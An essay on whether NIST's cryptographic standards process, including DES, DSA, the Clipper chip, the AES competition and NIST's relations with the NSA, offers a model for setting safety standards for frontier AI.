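# NIST's cryptographic standards as a model for governing frontier AI

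## Two ways to make a technical standard

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US government's measurement laboratory. It belongs to the Department of Commerce and has no general power to regulate companies. Since 1977 it has issued encryption standards that federal agencies must follow and that banks, phone makers and websites around the world mostly follow by choice. NIST chose the best known of these through an open competition, in which it published a call for designs and let cryptographers everywhere attack the entries for years before making its choice. NIST has a smaller role in artificial intelligence. US policy leaves AI standards mainly to private bodies whose members are mostly companies, while NIST convenes meetings and publishes voluntary guidance.

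NIST's record on encryption standards is an obvious example for people who want firmer rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Whether it is a good example depends on which features of NIST's approach could carry over to frontier AI safety and which depend on cryptography itself.

### Standards, regulations and guidance

A technical standard is a written specification that many people use repeatedly so that their products, tests or methods match. The official US definition, in the White House Office of Management and Budget's instructions to agencies (*OMB Circular A-119*, 2016), covers rules for products and production methods, definitions of terms, test methods, data formats, labels and related management practices. It excludes institutional codes of ethics, so an AI company's statement of its values would not count.

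A technical standard can state the result a product must achieve and leave the method open, or it can prescribe the design. OMB tells agencies to prefer the first kind, called performance standards, where feasible. Encryption standards are nonetheless among the most prescriptive. They specify every step of the calculation, because two computers that differ in one step cannot read each other's messages.

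A technical standard is voluntary unless a law, regulation or contract requires people to follow it. Regulators often make an existing standard mandatory by citing it in a rule, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. The World Trade Organization reserves the term "technical regulation" for documents "with which compliance is mandatory". For example, ASTM International, a private standards body, had a voluntary safety specification for bunk beds. In 2000 the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued stricter mandatory rules to protect children from death and injury by entrapment (Reczek, 2025, *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards*).

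Most of what NIST publishes on AI is guidance. The agency hopes for "voluntary adoption" of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft on testing AI models with standard sets of questions. In November 2026 it asked for comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the government's new name for AI, and uplift is the improvement in what people can do with an AI's help. A developer could ignore both documents without breaking any rule.

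Voluntary advice can acquire legal weight, though. In *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, Choi gives the example of a 2018 Ohio law that shields businesses from data-breach lawsuits if they have followed a recognized security framework, such as NIST's voluntary one. Officials and journalists also use the word "standard" loosely. In July 2026, Stan reported in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* that the US government was negotiating "voluntary standards" for the release of advanced models. Terms that a government negotiates with a few firms come from neither of the two routes described below.

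### The consensus route

A consensus standard is one that the members of a private or international body agree among themselves. The members are mostly companies and, in international bodies, national delegations. OMB sets five conditions for such a body:

- Any interested party can take part.
- No single interest dominates the decisions.
- Members get proper notice, time to study drafts and a fair way of settling disputes.
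- They can appeal on procedure.
- The outcome has general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity.

The *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995*, which became law in March 1996, requires all federal agencies to use standards from consensus bodies by default. Under section 12(d), agencies must also take part in those bodies' work when that serves the public interest and fits their missions and budgets. An agency may use another standard if using a consensus standard would be "inconsistent with applicable law or otherwise impractical". The agency's head must then send an explanation to the Office of Management and Budget, which summarizes the year's explanations for Congress.

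The Office of Management and Budget gives mostly economic reasons for the preference. The government saves the cost of writing its own standards, companies get an incentive to develop standards that help them grow and trade, and agencies can draw on private expertise. Congress has since put the point more strongly, calling voluntary consensus standards from an industry-led process the "cornerstone" of the US system (PolicyRisk, *Title 42, §18951*).

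The exception is broad, because OMB counts using a consensus standard as "impractical" even when the standard would merely be inadequate or less useful than another. An agency may also write its own standard if no suitable consensus standard exists. The 1995 Act therefore creates a preference for consensus standards and a duty to explain departures from them, but it does not ban agencies from writing standards, which matters for a field as new as frontier AI.

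Agencies report using the exception only rarely. Reczek counts 83 government standards in use in place of consensus ones in fiscal year 2024, only two of them new. The Consumer Product Safety Commission wrote one of the new ones, on labels for button battery packs, after its staff reviewed fourteen existing standards and found that none met the labeling requirements Congress had set. The figure of 83 understates how much the government writes for itself, because it leaves out the Defense Department and NASA, which report separately, and because agencies need not report their own standards where no similar consensus standard exists.

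Consensus has a weakness where safety is at stake, because the people with the time and money to sit on committees tend to work for the companies that will have to comply. OMB tells agencies to consider whether fees and ways of participating shut out small firms, public interest groups and the general public. But the companies that will have to comply often know the technology best, and they are more likely to use a standard they helped write.

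### The direct route, and why it survived in cryptography

In direct standard-setting, a government agency writes and issues the standard itself. In 1965 Congress told NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, to develop uniform standards for federal data processing. The agency responded with the Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS). NIST writes each FIPS, and the Secretary of Commerce approves it. Federal agencies must follow it except in national security systems. The Special Publication (SP) ranks below the FIPS and contains NIST guidance that other rules often make binding.

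Encryption is close to the only part of this program that lasted. Choi, a professor of law and computer science, describes the rest as a long retreat. In its first decade NIST published 27 FIPS, mostly on simple matters such as punch cards, magnetic tape and codes for counties. It then moved slowly through programming languages, adopting COBOL in 1972, FORTRAN and BASIC by 1980, and C in 1991, when programmers had been using it for nearly twenty years. NIST at first wanted government programs to use only approved languages, but commercial software firms kept using better ones, agencies began to ignore the rule, and NIST eventually gave up. It has now withdrawn nearly all FIPS. Choi lists nine that remain, six of them on cryptography, and that list omits three more cryptographic standards that NIST issued in August 2024.

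Choi calls encryption "the exception that proves the rule," arguing that federal software standards work best when the task is narrow. If NIST, the agency with the most experience of federal standards, backed away from standardizing software, then lawmakers should not expect it to produce one uniform standard for safe software or safe AI. This is the main historical argument against using cryptography as a model for AI, and it is a serious one.

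Part of the evidence for Choi's argument is weaker than it looks. By Choi's own account, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organization, did most of the work on the programming language standards, and NIST adopted its specifications by reference. The standards that failed were therefore consensus standards with a federal mandate added, and they arrived years late. In the 1970s NIST estimated that a new standard took about three years to develop alone and five with an outside group such as ANSI. NIST's attempt to standardize the whole process of developing software, from planning to maintenance, supports Choi better. There the agency was promoting its own idea of how people should work, and Choi finds that its standards became less valuable as the task became more complex.

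NIST borrows a good deal from the consensus bodies when it develops cryptographic standards. NIST (2016) promises openness, transparency and a balance of interests, and the agency releases every draft for public comment. But members of a consensus body have to reach general agreement, whereas the final decision on a cryptographic standard "rests with NIST". The agency can therefore choose a design over the objections of a company whose design lost. A NIST standard can also become a consensus standard later. NIST published the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977, and by 1981 it was also an American National Standard, which the financial industry needed as electronic transactions spread.

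A final say is worth having only if outsiders trust the agency that holds it. In cryptography, the National Security Agency (NSA) complicates that trust because it both makes and breaks codes for the US government. It protects military and intelligence communications and approves the algorithms for classified information. It also intercepts foreign communications and reads what it can. NIST has good reason to want help from NSA mathematicians, who know a great deal about how codes fail. But people around the world use NIST's standards, including people whose messages the NSA would like to read. A backdoor in such a standard, a hidden weakness that lets whoever planted it defeat the protection, would help the code-breakers and put the government's own systems at risk if anyone else found it.

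### Ciphers, keys and the other building blocks

A cipher is a procedure for scrambling a message so that only someone with the right key can unscramble it. The key is a string of bits (zeros and ones). In modern practice, designers publish the procedure and users keep only the key secret. Open encryption standards depend on this. Anyone can read the specification, build it into a product or try to break it without endangering its users, as long as the design is sound. Cryptanalysis is the study of how to break cryptographic designs.

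With an ordinary cipher, both sides use the same key, so they first need a safe way to share it. Public-key encryption removes that need. Each person has two mathematically related keys and publishes one. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. This is secure only if nobody can work out the private key from the public one in any realistic amount of time. RSA, the best-known early system, relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors.

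Digital signatures use a key pair to prove where a document came from. The signer uses the private key to compute a short value from the document, and anyone with the public key can check that the value matches the document. If someone alters the document, the check fails.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length, without using a key. Signers normally sign the fingerprint rather than the whole file, so it must be practically impossible to find two files with the same fingerprint. Otherwise a forger could get a harmless contract signed and attach the signature to a ruinous one.

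Random number generators supply the unpredictable bits from which computers make keys. An attacker who can predict a generator's output can reconstruct the keys and defeat even a perfect cipher.

A visit to a bank's website uses nearly all of this. The bank's computer signs a fingerprint of the opening messages to prove its identity. It and the browser use public-key methods and random numbers to agree on a fresh key, and a fast ordinary cipher then protects the traffic. The browser and the bank's software may come from companies on different continents, and they can communicate only because both follow the same standards.

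### Measuring security in bits

Cryptographers measure a design's strength by its security level, the estimated work required by the best known attack. At a level of n bits, that attack takes about 2^n operations. No known attack on a well-designed cipher is much faster than trying every key, so the cipher's security level is close to its key length.

DES has 56-bit keys, which gives 2^56 possibilities, or about 7.2 × 10^16. An attacker who can test a trillion (10^12) keys per second would try them all in about 72,000 seconds, or 20 hours. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possibilities, about 3.4 × 10^38. At the same speed, the search would take 3.4 × 10^26 seconds, or roughly 11 billion billion years, which is almost 800 million times the age of the universe. On average the attacker would find the key halfway through, but even half that time is far too long. A machine a million times faster would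 try every DES key in less than a tenth of a second, but would still need about 11 trillion years to try every 128-bit key.

A key often has more bits than its security level. Known factoring methods are far faster than guessing, so a 2,048-bit RSA key gives only about 112 bits of security. A hash function with a 256-bit fingerprint gives 128 bits of security against someone finding two files with the same fingerprint, because that search takes only about 2^128 tries, the square root of the number of possible fingerprints.

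All these figures are based on the best attacks publicly known. Usually no one has proved that a better attack is impossible, so one good idea can lower them, and an intelligence agency may know an attack that it has not published. Even so, each figure gives everyone the same claim to test. If a designer claims 128 bits of security and a graduate student finds an attack that takes 2^90 operations, other experts can check the attack and confirm that the claim was wrong.

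Frontier AI safety has no equivalent unit to standardize. GovCIO Media's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards* describes a NIST finding that AI standards often lack clear metrics. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, points to the lack of agreed definitions and the rapid growth in possible uses. For almost any technology, a government could arrange for published drafts, years of public attempts to break a design, and a public agency with the final say, but it is much less clear that it could get an exact specification of safe behavior or a test of failure that rival experts would all accept.

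## Whom federal cryptographic standards bind, and where the NSA takes over

NIST's binding encryption standards also apply to some organizations outside the federal agencies, such as government contractors. They do not apply to military and intelligence systems, where the NSA sets the rules.

### Congress puts a civilian agency in charge

This division of authority came out of a dispute in the 1980s. In 1984 President Reagan signed a directive, NSDD-145, that made the NSA's director responsible for the security of government information systems, including civilian ones. Clinton Brooks, an assistant to the director, wrote in an internal memo that the NSA had "engineered" the directive, which took the job away from NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards. The US privacy group EPIC obtained the memo under the Freedom of Information Act and quotes it on its web page *Computer Security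 Act of 1987*.

In the *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988), Congress then returned to the bureau the responsibility for protecting sensitive but unclassified information in federal computers. The bureau had to draw on the NSA's technical guidelines, but only as far as it judged them suitable. The Secretary of Commerce could make the resulting standards binding. The President could overrule the Secretary, but could not delegate that power and had to notify Congress promptly.

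The Act also let the Secretary waive a binding standard if compliance would harm an agency's mission, or cost the agency a great deal without saving the government as much elsewhere. The Secretary could delegate this power to agency heads.

### The 1989 memorandum

In March 1989 the heads of NIST and the NSA signed a memorandum on how they would carry out the Act. *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* (Schneier, 1996) reprints it in full. NIST agreed to request the NSA's help on "all matters" related to cryptographic algorithms. The agencies also set up a working group, with three members chosen by each, to check that planned security techniques were consistent with national security before NIST made them public. If the agencies could not settle a disagreement within 60 days, either could take it to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and it could go on to the President. Nobody was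 to act on the matter in the meantime.

The NSA therefore had no formal veto, but it could delay a project for a long time. Two months later Milton Socolar of the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, told a House subcommittee that the memorandum seemed to give the NSA more than the advisory role Congress had intended. In *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, Socolar (1989) also pointed out that disputes could now reach the President before the Secretary had issued anything. The President could then stop a standard without the notice to Congress that the Act required.

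NIST replied that the review covered only proposals for new research and gave the working group no power to approve standards. Socolar thought that even under this narrower reading, the NSA could delay work that NIST considered justified. But the memorandum did not legally bind the Secretary of Commerce, and Socolar acknowledged that NIST might keep firm control in practice.

A memorandum still governed NIST's relationship with the NSA in 2016, when NIST wrote that technical staff from the two agencies met every month. NIST also acknowledged possible "tension" between its mission of promoting strong cryptography and the law enforcement and national security missions of other agencies.

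### The law today

Congress has rewritten the 1987 provisions several times, and NIST's current duties are in 15 U.S.C. 278g-3. NIST must consult the NSA and other agencies, give the public a chance to comment, and submit its standards to the Secretary of Commerce. The consultation is meant partly to make NIST's standards complement those for national security systems, but the section does not require the NSA's consent. A neighboring section guarantees the NSA at least one seat on the advisory board that reviews proposed standards.

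Under 40 U.S.C. 11331, the Secretary of Commerce makes standards "compulsory and binding" as far as the Secretary finds necessary for efficiency or security. Minimum security requirements must always be binding. The Secretary has six months to decide on a standard that NIST submits. The President can still disapprove or change it, but must now publish a notice in the Federal Register. An agency may set stricter rules for its own systems as long as they include everything in the binding standard.

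The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 (FISMA) replaced the 1987 Act and contained no waiver clause, so agencies could no longer get waivers, even though several older standards still described how to apply for one. An agency that dislikes a mandatory FIPS now has to follow it or persuade the government to change it. This makes the standards harder to evade, but it also means obsolete standards do more harm while they remain in force. Route Fifty's *Sea change at NIST aims to ease agencies’ tech adoption* (2015) gives the difficulty of getting waivers as a reason for NIST to update or retire old standards.

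In late 2002, Congress passed two laws within a month of each other that conflicted over who approves the standards. One gave the final decision to the Secretary of Commerce, and the other gave it to the director of the Office of Management and Budget. Congress didn't resolve the conflict until 2022, when it gave the decision to the Secretary.

### From draft to binding standard

NIST starts work on a FIPS when a law or executive order requires it, or when it sees a pressing federal need that no acceptable consensus standard meets. According to NIST's *Procedures for Developing FIPS (Federal Information Processing Standards) Publications*, the agency first announces its plan in the Federal Register and takes comments, usually for 30 to 90 days. A second notice summarizes the comments and explains the next steps, which may include a call for candidate algorithms. NIST then publishes its choice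 or a draft for comment, and can issue another draft if the comments lead to large changes. NIST's management sends the final text to the Secretary, and the standard becomes official when the Secretary approves it and a last notice announces it.

NIST reviews each FIPS at least every five years. Withdrawing one also requires public comment and the Secretary's approval. In June 2025, for example, NIST proposed to withdraw FIPS 198-1, which specifies a way to check that nobody has altered a message. The notice, listed in Justia's *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, asked for comments before the proposal went to the Secretary.

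Even an approved FIPS may be optional. Each one has an applicability section that states when agencies must use it, according to NIST's *FIPS General Information*. NIST's *Compliance FAQs* say that a mandatory FIPS also binds companies with government contracts and state agencies that run federal programs such as Medicaid and unemployment insurance. An agency cannot comply by using a product that merely claims to follow the standard, because NIST treats encryption that has not passed its official tests as providing no protection.

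The law guarantees a new standard a large group of users, and other companies adopt it for commercial reasons. A firm that wants federal customers must build the approved algorithms into its products, and selling everyone the same version is usually cheaper. Its products also have to exchange messages with other firms' products. The specifications are free to copy, and NIST prefers algorithms without patent fees because it has found that this helps a standard to spread.

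### The NSA's side of the line

FIPS do not apply to national security systems. The legal definition, which NIST reproduces, covers systems used for intelligence, military command, or code-making and code-breaking related to national security, as well as systems that are part of a weapon or hold classified information. It also covers systems critical to military or intelligence missions, but not routine ones such as payroll. NIST writes the guidelines for identifying national security systems in coordination with the NSA, so the NSA has some say in which systems come under its authority.

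The NSA's director sets the cryptographic requirements for these systems as their "National Manager". They include most Defense Department and intelligence systems, such as GPS and the military's network for unclassified traffic, according to Stern's (2026) presentation on the NSA's rules, *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements*.

For commercial products in these systems, the NSA mostly picks from NIST's menu. Its current list is the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0, or CNSA 2.0, which it announced in 2022 to protect against future quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and the other public-key methods in wide use today. NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) gives the following choices:

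| Purpose | What the NSA approves | NIST document |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encryption | AES with 256-bit keys | FIPS 197 |
| Agreeing on a secret key | ML-KEM-1024 | FIPS 203 |
| Digital signatures | ML-DSA-87 | FIPS 204 |
| Hashing | SHA-384 or SHA-512 | FIPS 180-4 |
| Signing software and firmware only | LMS or XMSS | SP 800-208 |
| Hashing inside hardware only | SHA3-384 or SHA3-512 | FIPS 202 |

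ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87 are each the strongest of the three versions that NIST offers. The NSA leaves out other NIST standards altogether. For example, it does not approve SLH-DSA, a signature method that NIST standardized in 2024, for any use in national security systems. The NSA says adding more algorithms would generally make it harder for systems to work together. In March 2026, Stern expected no major changes to the list during the move to quantum-resistant methods.

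The NSA says it is not dictating to anyone outside national security systems, but it expects some outsiders to follow the list so they can communicate with those systems. It can also grant exceptions to its rules, whereas ordinary agencies can no longer get exceptions to a mandatory FIPS.

The NSA has its own stake in the strength of the algorithms it shares with other users. This gives those users some reassurance, but not about standards or settings that the NSA leaves off its own list.

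### DES: a short key and a strong design

The two agencies were working together before Congress defined their roles. When the National Bureau of Standards asked for encryption designs in 1973 and 1974, it had little expertise of its own, so it asked the NSA to help evaluate them. The only serious candidate came from IBM and became DES in 1977.

DES encrypts 64 bits at a time. It splits them into two halves and mixes the halves over 16 rounds, using a different part of the key each time. In each round, eight small lookup tables called S-boxes replace groups of six bits with groups of four. The rest of the cipher mostly moves and combines bits in ways an attacker could undo with algebra, so the strength of DES depends heavily on the S-boxes.

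Critics had two complaints about the NSA's part. One was the 56-bit key. A declassified NSA history by Thomas Johnson records that the NSA wanted IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that the two compromised on 56. Removing those 8 bits made it 256 times easier to search for a key, and removing the other 8 would have made it another 256 times easier. In 1977 the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that $20 million would buy a machine with a million chips that could try every key in about a day. Few organizations could have afforded one, but the NSA was an obvious candidate. By 1998 a privacy group had built a working machine for far less.

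The other complaint was that the S-box tables were public but IBM and the NSA kept the reasons for their values secret, and some suspected a backdoor. Those reasons began to emerge around 1990, when the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a method called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the differences pass through the rounds. Some outcomes appear slightly too often, which reveals parts of the key. The method seriously weakened several other ciphers, but DES resisted it well. The attack on full DES needed about 2^47 chosen messages of 64 bits each, more than a million gigabytes of text that the attacker must get the victim to encrypt. Biham and Shamir also found that DES would have been much weaker with random S-boxes.

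In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained why. The team had known about the attack by 1974 and had chosen the S-boxes to resist it. After talking to the NSA, IBM kept its reasons secret because publishing them would have revealed a powerful technique that worked against other ciphers. Accounts differ on who deserves the credit. Johnson writes in his history that the NSA worked with IBM to strengthen the S-boxes, while Walter Tuchman, who led the IBM team, insisted that the NSA had not dictated any of the design.

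Both suspicions were reasonable on the evidence available in 1977, but only the one about the key length proved right. The people who knew that the S-boxes were sound could not say so without giving away the secret, so users had to trust the government for well over a decade. Many did, including banks, which adopted DES by choice. Federal agencies had to use it for sensitive data.

### DSA: binding on agencies, optional for everyone else

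In 1991 NIST proposed the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), which the NSA had designed, as a standard for digital signatures. Most of the industry had expected it to choose RSA, which many companies already used. NIST said little at first about where DSA came from. In a text archived by the PRIVACY Forum, an email digest, the NSA says it also designed changes to the standard at NIST's request.

DSA relies on the difficulty of reversing a calculation with remainders. The signer picks a secret number x and publishes y, the remainder when g^x is divided by a prime p. For example, if g = 2, p = 23 and x = 7, then g^x is 128 and y is 13. Anyone can find x by trying values when the numbers are this small, but no one knows a practical way to find it when p is large enough.

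Unlike RSA, DSA can sign messages but was not designed to encrypt them. Critics suspected that the NSA liked DSA because it let the government promote signatures without also spreading strong encryption. NIST's stated reasons for choosing it included avoiding patent fees. Critics also objected that the prime modulus p had only 512 bits, and NIST raised the maximum to 1,024 before the standard took effect in 1994.

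Federal agencies had to use the new standard, DSA, but much of the private sector stayed with RSA. The government wanted to exchange signed documents with everyone else, so it had to accept RSA too, and NIST added it to the standard in 1998. In 2023, NIST stopped approving DSA for new signatures.

DSA also shows why a product can follow a standard and still be insecure. For each signature, the signer picks a new secret number k and computes s from k × s = h + x × r, counting only remainders after division by a second prime. Here h is the document's fingerprint, x is the private key, and r is a public number calculated from k. If a signer uses the same k for two documents, an attacker has two equations with only two unknowns, k and x, and can solve for both. Sony made this mistake with a later version of DSA, and in 2010 hackers worked out the key it used to sign PlayStation 3 software. NIST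 had warned in its original proposal that conformance "does not assure that a particular implementation is secure".

### The Clipper chip: official and unwanted

By the early 1990s, cheap encryption was making wiretaps harder for the police. The government responded with a chip called Clipper, which strongly encrypted telephone calls but allowed investigators to decrypt them. In February 1994 the Secretary of Commerce approved the design as FIPS 185, the Escrowed Encryption Standard.

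The NSA had designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, whose 80-bit key allowed about 17 million times as many possible keys as DES. Each chip also had its own permanent key, which the government split into two parts and planned to store with separate escrow agents, so that neither agent could use it alone. At the start of a call, the chip sent out a 128-bit field containing its serial number and the key for that call, which was encrypted with the permanent key. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could read the serial number, ask the two agents for their parts, rebuild the permanent key and use it to decrypt the call.

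The escrow scheme depended on keeping the Skipjack cipher secret, because if the government had published it, anyone could have built it without the escrow feature. Only tamper-resistant hardware could contain the cipher, and at first only one company made the chips. An independent panel had examined Skipjack, but most cryptographers could not study it.

NIST published the proposal and asked for comments, as it usually does. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) counts 298 comments from industry and individuals, nearly all of them opposed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had collected 225 of them by email, so the comments were not a random sample of opinion. But of the 22 industry organizations that responded, 15 objected to the secret algorithm, and eight thought the standard would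 make American companies less competitive abroad. A member of NIST's advisory board called the proposal "content-free" because it left out so much.

NIST made some technical changes but kept the secret cipher and the escrow system. It answered many objections by pointing out that use of the standard was voluntary, even for federal agencies. FIPS 185's main legal effect was to let agencies buy Clipper devices without a waiver from the rule that required DES. NIST expected the escrow system to cost about $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run.

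Later in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the escrow system using a prototype device from the same program. The receiving device checked the 128-bit field with a checksum of only 16 bits, which has 65,536 possible values. A user could try random fields until one passed, then use Skipjack without the police being able to recover the key. The NSA released the cipher in 1998, and outside researchers found no practical attack on the full version. As with DES, the secret part was reasonably sound, but the panel's review of the cipher did not prevent the flaw in the system around it.

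Few people outside the government bought Clipper devices. Route Fifty reports that commercial vendors "never warmed to the idea". Customers had little reason to buy a phone whose calls the government could decrypt when they could buy one without that access, and foreign customers had even less. FIPS 185 nevertheless remained a federal standard until October 2015, when NIST announced that it was withdrawing six old standards.

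Clipper is limited evidence of what a government can force people to use, because it was never compulsory. It does show that public comment has little value when the agency has already decided on the features that people object to. A legal mandate could have made federal agencies use Clipper phones, but it could not have made a foreign bank trust them. Current law would make a similar standard harder to justify, because it directs NIST not to require "specific technological solutions or products". A published algorithm that any company can build fits that rule more easily than a secret one available only in an approved chip.

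## The AES competition, 1997 to 2001

In 1997, people pooling thousands of ordinary computers took 96 days to find a DES key by trying one key after another, and some doubted that a real attacker could gather so much computing power. That doubt became hard to defend in 1998, when a purpose-built machine called Deep Crack found a key the same way in 56 hours. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and two companies had built it for less than $250,000, according to Berson (2020) in *The AES Project*.

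NIST had begun looking for a replacement in January 1997. Smid (2021), who led the project at NIST, describes the agency's options in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*. NIST could have moved everyone to Triple DES, which runs DES three times. This gives up to about 112 bits of security but takes about three times as long. It could also have left the job to private bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical rules and was setting up its own committees. NIST decided instead to find a new cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Smid thought that after the Clipper chip, people would resist any cipher the government designed and judged by itself. NIST also had few cryptographers and no money to pay outside ones.

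### From 15 candidates to five

NIST published draft requirements in January 1997 and discussed them at a workshop that April. The 73 participants wanted keys of 128 and 256 bits to be mandatory. Smid considers this very significant because critics had attacked the government's choice of key length for DES for twenty years, and this time an open meeting produced the choice. Few academics came, so NIST held its later meetings alongside conferences that cryptographers already attended.

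In September 1997, NIST formally called for a cipher that encrypts 128 bits at a time, with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. Entrants had to supply a full specification, working code, an analysis of how the cipher resisted known attacks, and a statement about patents. NIST received 21 submissions, of which 15 were complete. They came from large companies such as IBM and Deutsche Telekom, from academics, and from a firm in Costa Rica.

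The NSA did not enter. Berson writes that some of its staff badly wanted to, but the agency was going to advise NIST on the candidates, and its leaders saw that competing as well would destroy trust in the process. NIST also worried that it might have to reject a cipher without saying why if the NSA found a classified weakness in it. NIST never resolved this problem. Smid says the team went ahead and hoped it would not arise, and it didn't.

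The attacks began at the first conference, in California in August 1998. By Berson's account, Deutsche Telekom's team was still presenting its cipher, MAGENTA, when Richard Schroeppel broke it from the audience. Schroeppel's own entry, HPC, soon turned out to have a flaw. For one 128-bit key in every 256, about a billion other keys produced identical encryption. Analysts also reported attacks on LOKI97, FROG and DEAL.

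Most of these attacks were far from practical. The one on LOKI97 needed about 2^56 blocks of text, more than a million terabytes. But a cipher with 128-bit keys should not have an attack that much faster than trying every key, and *Status Report on the First Round* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 1999) explains that NIST made its first cut on security. NIST checked the findings on MAGENTA, LOKI97 and HPC itself. The five affected ciphers were also among the slowest, which made them easy to drop.

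At the second conference, in Rome in March 1999, NIST asked participants which candidates should advance to the next round. The five damaged ciphers took the bottom five places. NIST treated the poll as unofficial, but in August it chose the same five finalists that the participants had favored.

| Finalist | Designers | Votes for and against, March 1999 | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rijndael | Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen | 77 to 1 | 10, 12 or 14, depending on key length |
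| RC6 | RSA Laboratories | 79 to 6 | 20 |
| Twofish | Bruce Schneier and colleagues | 64 to 3 | 16 |
| MARS | IBM | 58 to 6 | 32, of which 16 form the core |
| Serpent | Ross Anderson, Eli Biham and Lars Knudsen | 52 to 7 | 32 |

### Why rivals attacked each other's designs for free

NIST offered no prize money. Smid thought that even if it had found some, a research contract would probably have gone to only one vendor. The winner would get the honor of having designed a government standard, and analysts would get good subjects for papers and dissertations. Berson adds that the work was fun and that winning helped careers. Entrants had another reason to look for flaws in rival designs, since eliminating a rival improved their own chances.

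Such attackers are hardly neutral, but this matters less in cryptanalysis than in other fields, because other experts can check the calculation. In April 2000 Knudsen, one of Serpent's designers, announced an attack on a shortened version of Twofish, then withdrew it two days later because it was wrong. In *The Twofish Team's Final Comments on AES Selection*, Schneier, Kelsey and colleagues (2000) describe this and admit that they had also overstated an attack on Twofish, their own cipher.

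Volunteers were less reliable for long, dull work. NESSIE, a European project also evaluating ciphers, told NIST that the security analysis of the finalists had been "very limited" compared with the 17 person-years IBM had spent on DES. Most papers at the last AES conference dealt with performance, which is easier to measure than security. Analysts also tended to prefer ciphers that looked easy to study, so a cipher with few published attacks might be strong or might just have received less attention.

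NIST wanted anyone in the world to be able to use the cipher without paying royalties, so its licensing condition required entrants to accept this if they won. The condition could not bind patent holders outside the competition, so NIST published the candidates and asked people to report any patent claims. NIST said intellectual property played no part in choosing among the finalists. It did influence the number of winners, because vendors feared that each extra algorithm would expose them to another set of patent claims.

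### How NIST made the choice

Security was NIST's most important criterion. The secondary criteria were cost (which included speed and memory), flexibility and simplicity. Nobody had found an attack on the full version of any finalist, and NIST judged all five secure enough, so the secondary criteria mattered a lot. Rijndael ran fast on ordinary computers, on dedicated chips and on smart cards with very little memory. Even the Twofish team ranked it among the fastest in both hardware and software. Serpent was fast in hardware but slow in software, and RC6 and MARS ran best on processors that could multiply quickly.

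The selection team considered giving each cipher a numerical score but decided against it. *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2000) gives the reasons: many of the criteria were subjective, the public did not agree on how to weight them, and a formula invented at the end would have looked unfair. The team instead made an overall judgment and published a long report explaining it.

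A vote would have favored the team with the most supporters present, though it would have removed the need for a formula. NIST also could not leave the decision to a conference, because the Secretary of Commerce had to approve any binding standard. Still, the participants clearly preferred Rijndael. *AES cryptosystem contenders... a look back*, a post on a mathematics mailing list, lists 86 votes for Rijndael and 10 against in a poll on the finalists, with Serpent second at 59 to 7. The post dates the poll to March 1999, before the finalists were known, so the figures probably come from the April 2000 conference.

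Smid calls the effort a consensus process, like those of private standards bodies. That fairly describes how NIST gathered evidence and made some of its decisions. For example, most people at the last conference wanted a single winner, and NIST agreed. But NIST overruled most of the finalists' designers on one important question, the number of rounds. At a panel in April 2000, each team named its favorite cipher other than its own. Rijmen chose RC6, and the other four teams chose Rijndael on condition that it had at least 18 rounds.

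NIST did not change the number of rounds. Its team pointed out that people disagreed about how many to add and to which ciphers, and that any change would make much of the performance testing outdated. Daemen and Rijmen also thought their original number was enough.

NIST announced on October 2, 2000, that it had chosen Rijndael. Some Europeans had expected NIST to favor IBM's cipher, MARS. Berson writes that the choice of a cipher by two Belgians surprised cryptographers but did not make them suspicious, because they had watched the whole process. NIST released a draft standard in February 2001, took comments for 90 days, and published the final version as FIPS 197 on November 26, 2001.

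### The argument over Rijndael's security margin

Rijndael arranges each 128-bit block as a four-by-four square of bytes, where a byte is eight bits. A round has four steps:

1. Replace every byte using a fixed table, the S-box.
2. Shift the rows of the square by different amounts.
3. Mix the bytes within each column (the last round skips this step).
4. Combine the result with part of the expanded key.

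One round is easy to undo. The security comes from repetition, so cryptanalysts attack shortened versions first and see how far they can get.

Schneier and colleagues compared the five finalists by "safety factor", the total number of rounds divided by the largest number that anyone had broken. A factor of 1 means the full cipher is broken. Serpent had 32 rounds and the best attack reached nine, so it scored 3.56. Twofish scored 2.67, MARS 1.90 and RC6 1.18. Rijndael came last with 1.11 for 128-bit keys. The Twofish team wanted a factor of at least 2, which for Rijndael meant 18 rounds. With 128-bit keys, that would have cut its speed by nearly half.

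The score understated Rijndael's security. The nine-round attack worked only against 256-bit keys, for which the full cipher has 14 rounds, and it required the victim to encrypt messages under 256 keys related in a way the attacker had chosen. Against 128-bit keys, the best attack reached seven rounds and needed nearly every possible block of text. NIST thought counting broken rounds was unfair to ciphers that attracted more scrutiny. It chose Rijndael even though it called that cipher's margin "adequate" and Serpent's "high".

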